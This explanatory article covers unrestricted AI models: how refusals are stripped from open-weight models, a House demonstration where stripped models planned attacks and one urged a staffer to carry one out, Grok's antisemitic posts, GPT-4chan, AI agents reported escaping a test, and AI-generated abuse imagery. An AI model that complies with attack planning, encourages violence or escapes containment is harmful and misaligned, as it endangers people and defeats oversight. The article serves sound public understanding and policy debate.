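# Unrestricted AI models: what people fear, how such models behave, and the dispute over releasing weights

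## What an unrestricted AI model is, and what people fear from it

An unrestricted AI model is a text or image model without the training or filters that make commercial chatbots refuse harmful requests. Some never had such limits, some had them until someone changed the model after its release, and in some cases the company behind a service has loosened its own rules. People commonly fear that such a model will help anyone build a weapon, plan an attack, break into a computer or make abusive images. This fear combines three claims: that the model will answer, that the answer gives the person an ability they lacked, and that people have come to harm as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence, and evidence that a model will answer is by far the easiest to get.

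### How developers build a chatbot, and where the limits sit

A chatbot begins as a program that predicts text. The developer trains a neural network on a huge amount of writing, trillions of word-pieces for the largest models, adjusting the network until it predicts the next piece well. The result is a very long list of numbers, the model weights, which determine what the model outputs for any input. A model acquires most of its core knowledge at this stage, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and that knowledge includes whatever dangerous material the writing contained.

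At this point the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The developer trains it further on sample instructions paired with good responses, and usually on people's ratings of competing answers, until it treats what a user types as a request. Safety training works in much the same way, using examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline. NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) that models with this training still comply with some harmful requests, while users complain that they refuse innocuous ones.

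The last layer sits outside the model. An external filter is a program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and can block either. A company that runs its model on its own computers can also watch for misuse, ban accounts, check who its customers are and withdraw the model.

All of this applies to a closed model, which people can reach only through the provider's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The person who runs it can leave the external filter switched off. The effects of safety training are in the weights, but further training or direct changes to the weights can remove them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for someone who has the weights.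 Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples) can undo the safeguards of any model, so a tamper-resistant design can only make removing them laborious.

A model's knowledge is harder to change than its behavior. If a developer leaves a whole field of dangerous science out of the training text, removing the model's refusals won't expose knowledge of that field, because the model never learned it. The research that Casper and colleagues review suggests that such gaps withstand tampering better than trained refusals do. The results are mixed, though, and a person with the right material can try to teach the model what it lacks.

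Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. When AISI tested two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks in 2026, safeguards barely interfered, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused. Users also get around the safety training of closed models by rewording their requests, and researchers have made closed models behave harmfully by using the fine-tuning services that some providers sell.

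A developer can withdraw a closed model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. Casper and colleagues counted more than three million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Even if OpenAI took down its own copy, the downloaded copies would still work, and their owners could pass them on.

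The same facts are why many researchers and companies want open weights. A hospital or law firm can run such a model privately without sending data to the developer, and the provider cannot alter or retire their copy. Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of AISI's own. The argument over whether developers should publish weights, which was the subject of a letter in July 2026, is about how to weigh these uses against the fact that nobody can take back a release.

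"Open-source" is an older and stricter term that comes from software. Strictly, an open-source model comes with its weights, its training code and a usable account of its training data, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Many open-weight models come with little more than the weights, although journalists and companies often use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters less for the risks at issue than for science, because the weights are enough to run a model and change it.

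### Four kinds of unrestricted model

Suppose someone asks for a rude limerick about their brother's cooking for his birthday. An ordinary commercial chatbot will probably write something mild, and an overcautious one might refuse to insult a real person.

A base model has had only the first stage of training, on text. It may not produce a limerick at all, because it treats the sentence as the opening of a document. The likeliest continuation could be another party request, as if from a list, or a forum reply saying the brother deserves better. A base model has no trained refusals, but it is also awkward to use, because users have to phrase each request as a text that the desired answer would complete.

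A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but has not learned to refuse any. If a user asks for a rude limerick, it writes one. Developers make such models mostly for their own use, because refusals get in the way of testing what a model can do. The public seldom gets access to them.

The stripped model is the kind that alarms legislators. It went through safety training, and then somebody with the weights removed its refusals. It also writes the limerick, usually in the chatty, obliging manner of the original chatbot, because the rest of its training is still there. Distributors call such models "uncensored" or "abliterated". NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that works with the Department of Homeland Security, uses "uncensored" for a model that is less likely to refuse and "abliterated" for one that does not refuse at all,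 but download sites use the labels more loosely.

Another case is a service whose provider has loosened its rules. It writes the limerick because the company has decided to allow rude jokes. The company may still block other requests, and it can see what users ask for and tighten the rules overnight.

So three of the four might return the same five lines, but they differ in who can put a limit back. A provider can restore one on its service, and a developer can keep a helpful-only model in-house, but nobody can restore limits on a stripped model running on a stranger's laptop.

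### Compliance rate, uplift and marginal risk

Researchers who test such models usually begin with the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out. They often use this rate because it is easy to measure and to compare across models.

Uplift is how much a model's help adds to what a person could do without it. It is harder to measure than the compliance rate, because it requires giving people a task and comparing those who have the model with a group who don't. For example, if 20 in 100 novices complete a difficult task with a search engine and books, and 23 in 100 complete it when they also have a model that refuses nothing, the model's compliance rate is 100% and its uplift is three percentage points.

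A model can therefore have a high compliance rate and pose almost no danger. Its answers may be wrong, vague or available in any library, and the hard part of the task may be getting the materials, money or manual skill, which text can't supply. If a weak old model and a strong new one both have their refusals removed, each may score 100% while only the strong one gives a useful answer. A low rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses nearly everything but gives one correct and rare piece of help with a weapon could do more damage than one that writes any insult on demand.

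Marginal risk applies the same reasoning to a release, counting only the risk it adds to what existing models, search engines and books already allow. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline includes stripped models already in circulation, each new release seems to add little risk, though many such releases can together add a lot. Without those models in the baseline, the newest release is blamed for abilities that people already had.

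The developer of one program for removing refusals told NPR, in the WYSU report, that an AI model is an information tool akin to a search engine. This is in effect an empirical claim about uplift, and it may be true of one task and false of another, since a model can also fit its answer to the asker's circumstances and take follow-up questions. He also made an objection about power that does not depend on this comparison. He said that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that unrestricted models for the powerful alone would "lock in power structures forever".

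### The demonstration to House members

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried AI models stripped of their restrictions at a closed-door session that NCITE ran with the House Homeland Security Committee. Politico's report, which the committee reprinted as *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), described a briefing for all House lawmakers, but NCITE later wrote that the session was for the committee's 33 members. The organisers used American and foreign models and concealed the models' names.

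NCITE's researchers had asked a restricted model and one stripped of its restrictions to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The restricted model declined, and the stripped one gave step-by-step instructions. Battafarano reports in *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks* that members and students then asked their own questions about attacks, explosives and other violence. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, typed a question about kidnapping a member of Congress and told reporters the reply took less than three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb.

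This is about as direct as evidence of compliance gets, but it shows almost nothing about uplift. Neither Politico nor NCITE reports that anyone checked the answers for accuracy or compared them with what a search engine returns, and for a nuclear bomb, fissile material is much harder to get than written instructions. Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cyber subcommittee, made a more modest claim that the session does support, that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". In a video he also spoke of a kind of black market, which understates his point, as WYSU's report notes, because the thousands of stripped models in circulation are on ordinary public websites.

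NCITE repeated the exercise on 1 September, and one exchange there pointed to a fear about encouragement more than information. A congressional staffer who had received a plan for a terrorist attack asked the model whether to go through with it, and the model answered yes. Samuel Hunter, who helps to lead the NCITE project, had told NPR in the spring that the "bubbly persona" of some stripped models troubled him more than their instructions did, because an isolated person might find in it the encouragement that nobody else would give. A single reply at a staged event cannot show how often that happens or whether anybody acts on it. But Hunter's concern is a fair objection to tests that compare a model's facts with a search engine's, because they would miss this effect.

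Restricted chatbots are a poor control group because they have also been linked to violence. Politico reported that Florida's attorney general had that week widened an investigation of OpenAI after a deadly shooting at Florida State University. The suspected gunman had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT.

### What the polls measure

There are many polls on AI in general, and those in the United States lean heavily negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gathers five surveys that use probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Random selection matters because opt-in polls can be unreliable. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

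In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. Pew asked 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. In 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. The size of the gap depends a lot on the choices offered. An Ipsos survey for ABC News and the Washington Post (2,545 adults, 9–13 October 2026) found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost no one in between.

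In two polls, a minority of registered voters judged AI beneficial overall. Fox News polled 1,005 voters in November 2025 and found that 50% thought AI was good in day-to-day life but only 37% thought it was good for society. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March 2026, 57% said AI's risks outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

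A few poll questions relate more closely to harmful output. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 52% were more worried about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll of 2,051 adults from 16–18 September, reports that most Americans worry that models will harm people on their own, and even more worry that people will use them to harm others. In the October Ipsos survey, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

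Misuse by people is the larger worry, and the case against unrestricted models rests on it. But these answers are weak evidence of what people think about such models in particular. The September polls followed weeks of news about AI agents that had escaped a test at OpenAI and broken into another company's systems, and those agents ran on a leading company's own models. Even the 91% who told Quinnipiac that it is important for the United States to establish "guardrails" were answering a question about what the country should do, and "guardrails" need not mean trained refusals. The news does not explain the general pessimism, because 55% already expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in Quinnipiac's March poll, before the OpenAI episode, compared with 53% in September.

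There is less polling data from outside the United States. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, cites a Public First poll for Politico of more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, France, Canada and the United States. The poll, conducted on 13–15 September 2026, found that between 45% and 51% favoured a pause in building more powerful systems.

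None of these questions mentions open weights or models without refusals, and polls that do are hard to find. A respondent who fears "AI being used by humans" may have in mind a model with its refusals removed, a commercial chatbot, a faked video or a military drone. Someone who fears misuse could still want the weights published, for privacy or because they distrust the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but the poll doesn't show whether that distrust makes them more or less likely to support open release.

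Exit polling from the November 2026 midterm elections is weaker evidence of fear of AI than it looks. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and they read the result as part of a mandate to act on AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports nearly the same number, but for voters who called AI data centers, the buildings that house the computers, a major factor. The two may well be one finding, because the networks shared a single exit poll in 2025. Large majorities opposed a data center in their own community, and CBS's polling earlier in the year had traced that opposition to the effect on the environment and local resources.

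## GPT-2, GPT-4chan and Grok: text models put before the public with few restrictions

The first models that reached the public with few restrictions produced only text, and people worried about hate and deception more than about weapons. Such text harms people when they read it, so a post full of slurs can hurt someone even if it teaches nobody anything. Uplift still matters, but people have always written slurs and false news without help, so it mostly means that one person can produce more of them at lower cost.

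In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to talk to young Americans. Tay picked up phrases from the people who wrote to it, and some users deliberately fed it racist and antisemitic ones or told it to repeat them. Within a day Tay was posting such messages, and Microsoft took it offline, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay was far cruder than the language models that came after it. Microsoft could switch it off because it ran on the company's own computers.

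### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a base model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. It could sometimes continue a short opening into a coherent page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords). OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights and published only a smaller version, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

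GPT-2's output was erratic. On well-covered topics such as Brexit it gave a reasonable result about half the time, and it did worse on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted it was not sure that withholding the model was right, and it knew other researchers could build the same thing. It wanted to limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

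OpenAI then released GPT-2 in steps. The February version had 124 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet published a model as large as OpenAI's, partly because Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had also held back their large models. Others published larger ones between August and November.

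Between steps, OpenAI and its partners looked for signs of danger and found that people believed the text. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects the combined work of a human and the model. It does not show uplift, meaning how much the model helped, because that would require a comparison with false articles that a person had written alone. OpenAI also cited a study closer to that comparison, which found that news written by Grover, a similar model, could be more plausible than human-written propaganda.

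In November the Cornell researchers' credibility scores for the three larger versions were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the full model. It was judging marginal risk against its own previous release. The last step added 0.19 points and the last two together added 0.84, so comparing each release only with the one before it understates the total increase.

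Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist propaganda, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. In August it had suggested that a working system would need 99.9% accuracy or better. Small error rates matter on platforms that handle large amounts of writing, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts flags 10,000 in every million.

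OpenAI reported in November 2019 that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases. Five years later, in a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said it had felt able to release the full weights because there had been no significant misuse. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could not monitor what people did with downloaded copies, and it acknowledged at the time that it could not know of every threat. Still, outsiders had some chance of noticing a large campaign of fake articles, since such a campaign has to reach readers to work.

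### The argument over withholding it

Researchers in language processing mostly disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported two common complaints, that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to create hype. Howard had helped to develop the methods behind such models, and he thought the complaints missed how startling the results were to people outside the field. By his estimate, an outsider could train the same model in a month on rented computers for about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error, so withholding the weights would give people a couple of months to prepare. It would shut out small organisations, but a foreign government that wanted to sway an election could easily pay for the training, and Howard ended undecided about the decision.

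Hugh Zhang opposed withholding GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society may have to restrict access to a dangerous destructive technology, but that a deceptive one loses most of its power once people know about it. Anyone can fake a photograph with Photoshop, his main example, but people have learned to doubt photographs. Zhang also accused OpenAI of choosing its best samples. He later added a correction because he had looked at the wrong page of raw output, and the real samples were closer to the chosen ones.

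The comparison with Photoshop works better for fake news than for abuse, because someone who receives a hundred hateful messages gains little from knowing that a program wrote them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disputes the comparison on different grounds, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never been so dependent on social media for the truth.

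A later criticism of staged release was that the developer picks which outsiders get early access, and they may hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board choose these outsiders. Some researchers still recommended staged release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

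*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) discusses an essay in which Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later at Anthropic, looked back on the decision. Clark compared it to a bet on the financial markets, where a person can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of timing it. Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20.

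### Why OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a service

OpenAI handled GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, differently, offering it from June 2020 only to approved customers through its own service. OpenAI (2020) said it did this because the service would earn money for research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model anyway, and the company could respond to misuse.

GPT-3 was a base model at that point, so OpenAI relied on restricting who could use it and for what. It reviewed each application before it went live, preferred narrow uses to ones that let people generate unlimited text, and promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, deception, radicalisation or spam.

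This arrangement later helped OpenAI catch misuse. In its 2024 comment, the company described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With downloaded weights, the hackers could have run the models without touching OpenAI's systems. Known cases of misuse will therefore tend to involve closed models, because someone is monitoring their use.

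The same arrangement protected OpenAI's business, and it is unclear from the record which motive mattered more. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025).

### What base models wrote by themselves

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 mainly addressed the risk of large-scale deception. It did not address what the smallest version, public since February 2019, might write for a user who meant no harm. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reported the best-known early measurement of such output.

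The researchers collected 100,000 sentences from web pages like those GPT-2 had learned from, and cut each sentence in half. They had a model write 25 short continuations of each first half, then scored each continuation with Perspective, an automated detector of abusive language. Perspective estimates the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion, and the researchers counted anything at 50% or above as toxic. They tested five models: GPT-1, the smallest GPT-2, GPT-3, and two versions of a model named CTRL, one for general web text and one for Wikipedia.

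For the roughly 77,000 harmless openings, the models produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 between 44% and 60% of the time, with GPT-2 at 48% and GPT-3 at 50%. For toxic openings, the range was 82% to 90%. Because these figures count the worst of 25 attempts, they can be high even when few continuations are toxic. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a toxic rate of about 3% per continuation would give a 50% chance of at least one. GPT-3 did about as badly as GPT-2 despite being more than a thousand times larger than the version tested.

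The models also produced toxic text with no opening at all. All five did so within 100 attempts.

The toxicity probably came from the training text. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set as toxic, although OpenAI had tried to exclude offensive Reddit communities when collecting them. At least 40,000 of the documents had also been shared in a pro-Trump community that Reddit had restricted because of its content. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on harmless text, its toxicity rate on harmless openings fell from 48% to 23%. Using a list of banned words instead lowered the rate only from 48% to 43%, and further training on toxic text raised it to 77%.

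Perspective is imperfect at detecting toxicity. On a sample of GPT-2's writing, it agreed with the researchers' own ratings 80% of the time. Such detectors also wrongly flag text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. *GLaM* (2021), a later paper that used the same test, found that the toxicity of another large model's output closely followed the toxicity of its prompts. It also points out that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many products.

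None of these five older models had safety training, and their scores can't be used to predict how a current chatbot behaves. They do show that, before adding any restrictions, a developer starts with a model that usually writes harmless text, sometimes writes hateful text, and bases its output on the text that comes before.

### GPT-4chan: a model trained on hate and released among its authors

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, publicly repeated the toxic part of that experiment on a far larger scale. He took GPT-J, an open-weight base model, and fine-tuned it on posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The board is known for racism, misogyny and conspiracy theories. According to The Next Web, the data contained over 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, and AI Incident Database's *AI Trained on 4Chan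 Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports 3.3 million threads. According to *Automated Trolling*, other researchers had already collected the posts and published them as a dataset.

Kilcher named the model GPT-4chan, and it wrote like the board. This was unsurprising, because it learned what he showed it. Later experiments, in which narrow training on flawed examples made models harmful in general, had much more surprising results. Kilcher then had bots running the model post on the board without disclosing that they were bots. The board gets about 150,000 posts a day, and the bots made about 15,000 in 24 hours and over 30,000 in a few days.

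Many users were confused at first and tried to work out who or what was posting so much. The Gradient reports that they soon concluded from the frequency of the posts that it was a bot, while AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* says it took them several days. Either way, users recognized the bots more by how much they posted than by what they wrote, and someone who posted less might have gone unnoticed for longer.

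Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,400 times, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Hugging Face then disabled access, citing the model's research scope and its deliberate use to generate harmful content such as hate speech, according to the notice quoted in *The Strange Saga of GPT-4chan*. The same post mentions that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Kilcher emphasized this result, but a model can do well on the test and still write racist abuse.

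Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political scientist there, led a public protest against the GPT-4chan project. People at IBM, Meta, OpenAI and other companies joined them. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that anyone could download the model, though she saw nothing wrong in building and testing one like it. Another critic suggested following the rules for some medical datasets, whose users must apply for access and, in one case, pass a course in research ethics.

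Kilcher replied on the model's discussion page, Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*. He challenged Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that was possible with his model but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". This is partly convincing as a defence of publishing the weights, because the original model and the data were both public and a determined person could have repeated his work. But publishing the weights made that work unnecessary, and a list of swear words can't hold a conversation. His challenge also did not address the complaint about the bots. Kilcher himself had used them to put tens of thousands of posts, many of them hateful, in front of people who had not agreed to take part.

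### Grok: a commercial chatbot with changed instructions

The Grok affair of July 2025 involved a closed model from a large company, Elon Musk's xAI. People can ask Grok questions publicly on Musk's social network X, and it replies publicly. Like other commercial chatbots, Grok is given a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's message. Changing these instructions changes the chatbot's behavior immediately, without retraining.

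xAI had already had trouble with them. In February 2025 one of its engineers told Grok to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In May Grok began to raise the subject of "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed a change that an employee had made without authorisation. It promised tighter control and said it would publish the instructions.

xAI updated Grok again at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, as ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies, and X deleted some of the posts. In its first statement, quoted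 in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

xAI apologised on 12 July. It explained that the update had brought old instructions back into use, and that these had changed how Grok interpreted users' posts and left it open to imitating extremist ones. The update was meant to make Grok act more like a human. iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) carries the company's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI said it had removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new instructions. Turkey banned Grok over insults to its president. The head of X, Linda Yaccarino, resigned that week too, but she gave no sign that Grok was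 the reason, and she had reportedly been planning to leave for months.

Some people doubted the explanation. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly begun using Grok 4 before launching it. She says in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* that a real repair would probably need retraining, and that filters and new instructions would be "Band-Aids". The Decoder was also sceptical, noting that Musk had said he wanted to train Grok on "politically incorrect facts", and that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion.

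The timing fits xAI's account, since the posts followed the update and stopped once the company intervened. But xAI added a filter and changed the instructions within the same few days, so Grok's better behavior afterwards doesn't show which change caused the improvement. Outsiders couldn't test the same model with the old instructions. "Independent" is probably too strong in any case, because instructions can only bring out what a model has already learned to write, and a model with firmer safety training might have ignored the same instructions.

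### The causes compared, and the harm on record

GPT-2, GPT-4chan and Grok could all produce hateful text, but for different reasons. GPT-2 had no safety training and could continue a text in many styles, including hateful ones, depending largely on the opening. GPT-4chan normally produced hateful text because of its fine-tuning. Hugging Face could take down its own copy of the model but had no power over the other 1,400 copies. If xAI's account is right, Grok's underlying model usually behaved well, but a few lines of text made it misbehave, and the company could reverse those in a day.

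A closed service therefore gave its owner the most control, but it also had by far the largest audience. A careless change to Grok's instructions reached the readers of a major social network overnight. They did not have to download anything or seek out a hateful chatbot to encounter one, and only xAI employees could have caught the mistake beforehand.

The documented harm is narrower than what people feared. For GPT-2, it consists of laboratory results in which readers found the model's text credible and researchers could make it write propaganda. No one observed the disinformation campaigns and phishing waves that OpenAI feared. GPT-4chan did real harm by deceiving and abusing people on a forum, but the board was already full of such posts, and it's hard to say how much worse the bots made it. Critics feared that others would use downloaded copies of the model for harassment, but press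 accounts of the affair describe no such case.

Grok posted antisemitic abuse publicly, where the people it targeted could read it. Most of these posts attacked a group, unlike the sexual images that Grok's image tool later produced, so harm to individuals is hard to trace. Another fear is that such posts would lead someone to violence. Assessing that requires evidence of what readers did next, but the reporting on the episode covers the posts and the company's response and includes almost nothing about readers.

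## Stable Diffusion and Grok's image tool: sexual images of children and of real people

A sexual image of a real person, made without consent, harms that person directly, even if it is inaccurate, whereas bomb instructions cause harm only if they work and someone follows them. People with enough skill and time could already fake sexual images of real people, so image models mainly add speed, ease and reach, as text models do for hateful text.

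### Stable Diffusion and a filter that users could leave out

In August 2022 Stability AI, a London company, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model developed with researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway. The model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a text description, until a picture remains. It learned to do this from captioned images on the web. Unlike OpenAI's rival model, DALL-E 2, which ran only on OpenAI's computers, Stable Diffusion could run on a good home graphics card, where no company could see the requests.

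Stability AI supplied the model with an external filter that compared each finished picture with a list of sexual concepts and replaced any match with a black image. The licence also forbade using the model to exploit or harm minors. But anyone who ran the model on their own computer could leave the filter out. The model itself had no trained refusals like a chatbot's, because it had only learned to draw what a caption describes.

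Users soon extended the model with add-ons, small files that adjust its weights so that it can draw a particular subject. Someone trains an add-on using pictures of that subject, and anyone else can load it on top of the original model. An illustrator can use one to keep a character's face the same from page to page, but the same technique can produce sexual images of a classmate or a politician. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons and similar models for depicting identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. The download count doesn't show what users made, and some of the pictures were surely harmless.

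For children the technique has a crueller use. Offenders can train models on photographs of real abuse, IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains, and so produce new images of a child who has already been a victim. (The IWF, or Internet Watch Foundation, is a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down.)

### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links with captions, compiled by a German non-profit. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

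Thiel could not check the pictures by looking at them, because viewing or keeping child abuse images is generally a crime. He started with links that LAION's software had marked as probably unsafe, and compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images. Child-protection organisations, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped check the results. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

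That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million, and the true number is almost certainly higher. Fingerprint matching mostly finds images that somebody has already catalogued, and many of the links were dead by the time he looked. How much these pictures affected what the model could draw is less clear. Thiel cautioned that a model which has learned what children and adult pornography look like can combine the two, though he thought the abuse images probably still had some influence. His finding shows that developers built image models from a dataset that pointed to records of real abuse, but not that the models would have been safe without them.

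### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The IWF's analysts first saw AI-generated abuse images in the spring of 2023. That autumn they examined one dark-web forum, where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. They assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 illegal under UK law.

| What the IWF counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
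| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 in 2024 | 491 in 2025 |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 in 2024 | 8,029 in 2025 |
| AI videos alone | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 |
| AI still images alone | more than 4,500 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |

The table shows that the number of AI videos the IWF found rose by more than 26,000% in 2025, while the total for videos and still images together rose by 14%. The video increase, which made the headlines, is measured against only 13 videos in 2024, when realistic AI video was just becoming possible. The 14% figure comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the table's 2024 total is calculated from it. Subtracting the videos from both totals suggests that the number of still images the IWF found fell by roughly a third in 2025. But Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated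 Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts found more still images in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The IWF placed 65% of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most severe category in UK law, and 97% of the illegal AI images it assessed that year showed girls.

AI material is still a small part of what the charity handles. It confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), so the 491 reports with AI material make up about 0.16%. But a report can cover a page with many images, and the true share is probably higher. The IWF notes that its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts, so some AI images must pass as photographs, and more will as the models improve.

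None of these counts is broken down by the model that made the images. In 2023 it was reasonable to suspect open-weight models, since the big commercial image services had filters and offenders on the forums discussed software they could run at home. By 2025 the IWF was describing single applications that produce abuse images with little effort. Such an application may be a service built on an open-weight model, but nobody can tell that from the image alone. Closed services contribute too. In January 2026 the IWF said it had found illegal images of girls that dark-web users claimed to have made with Grok. The counts also omit images that people make and keep at home, which is the use that open weights best protect from detection.

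Court cases can sometimes show which model made the images, which the counts do not. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of young children and sending some to a 15-year-old boy.

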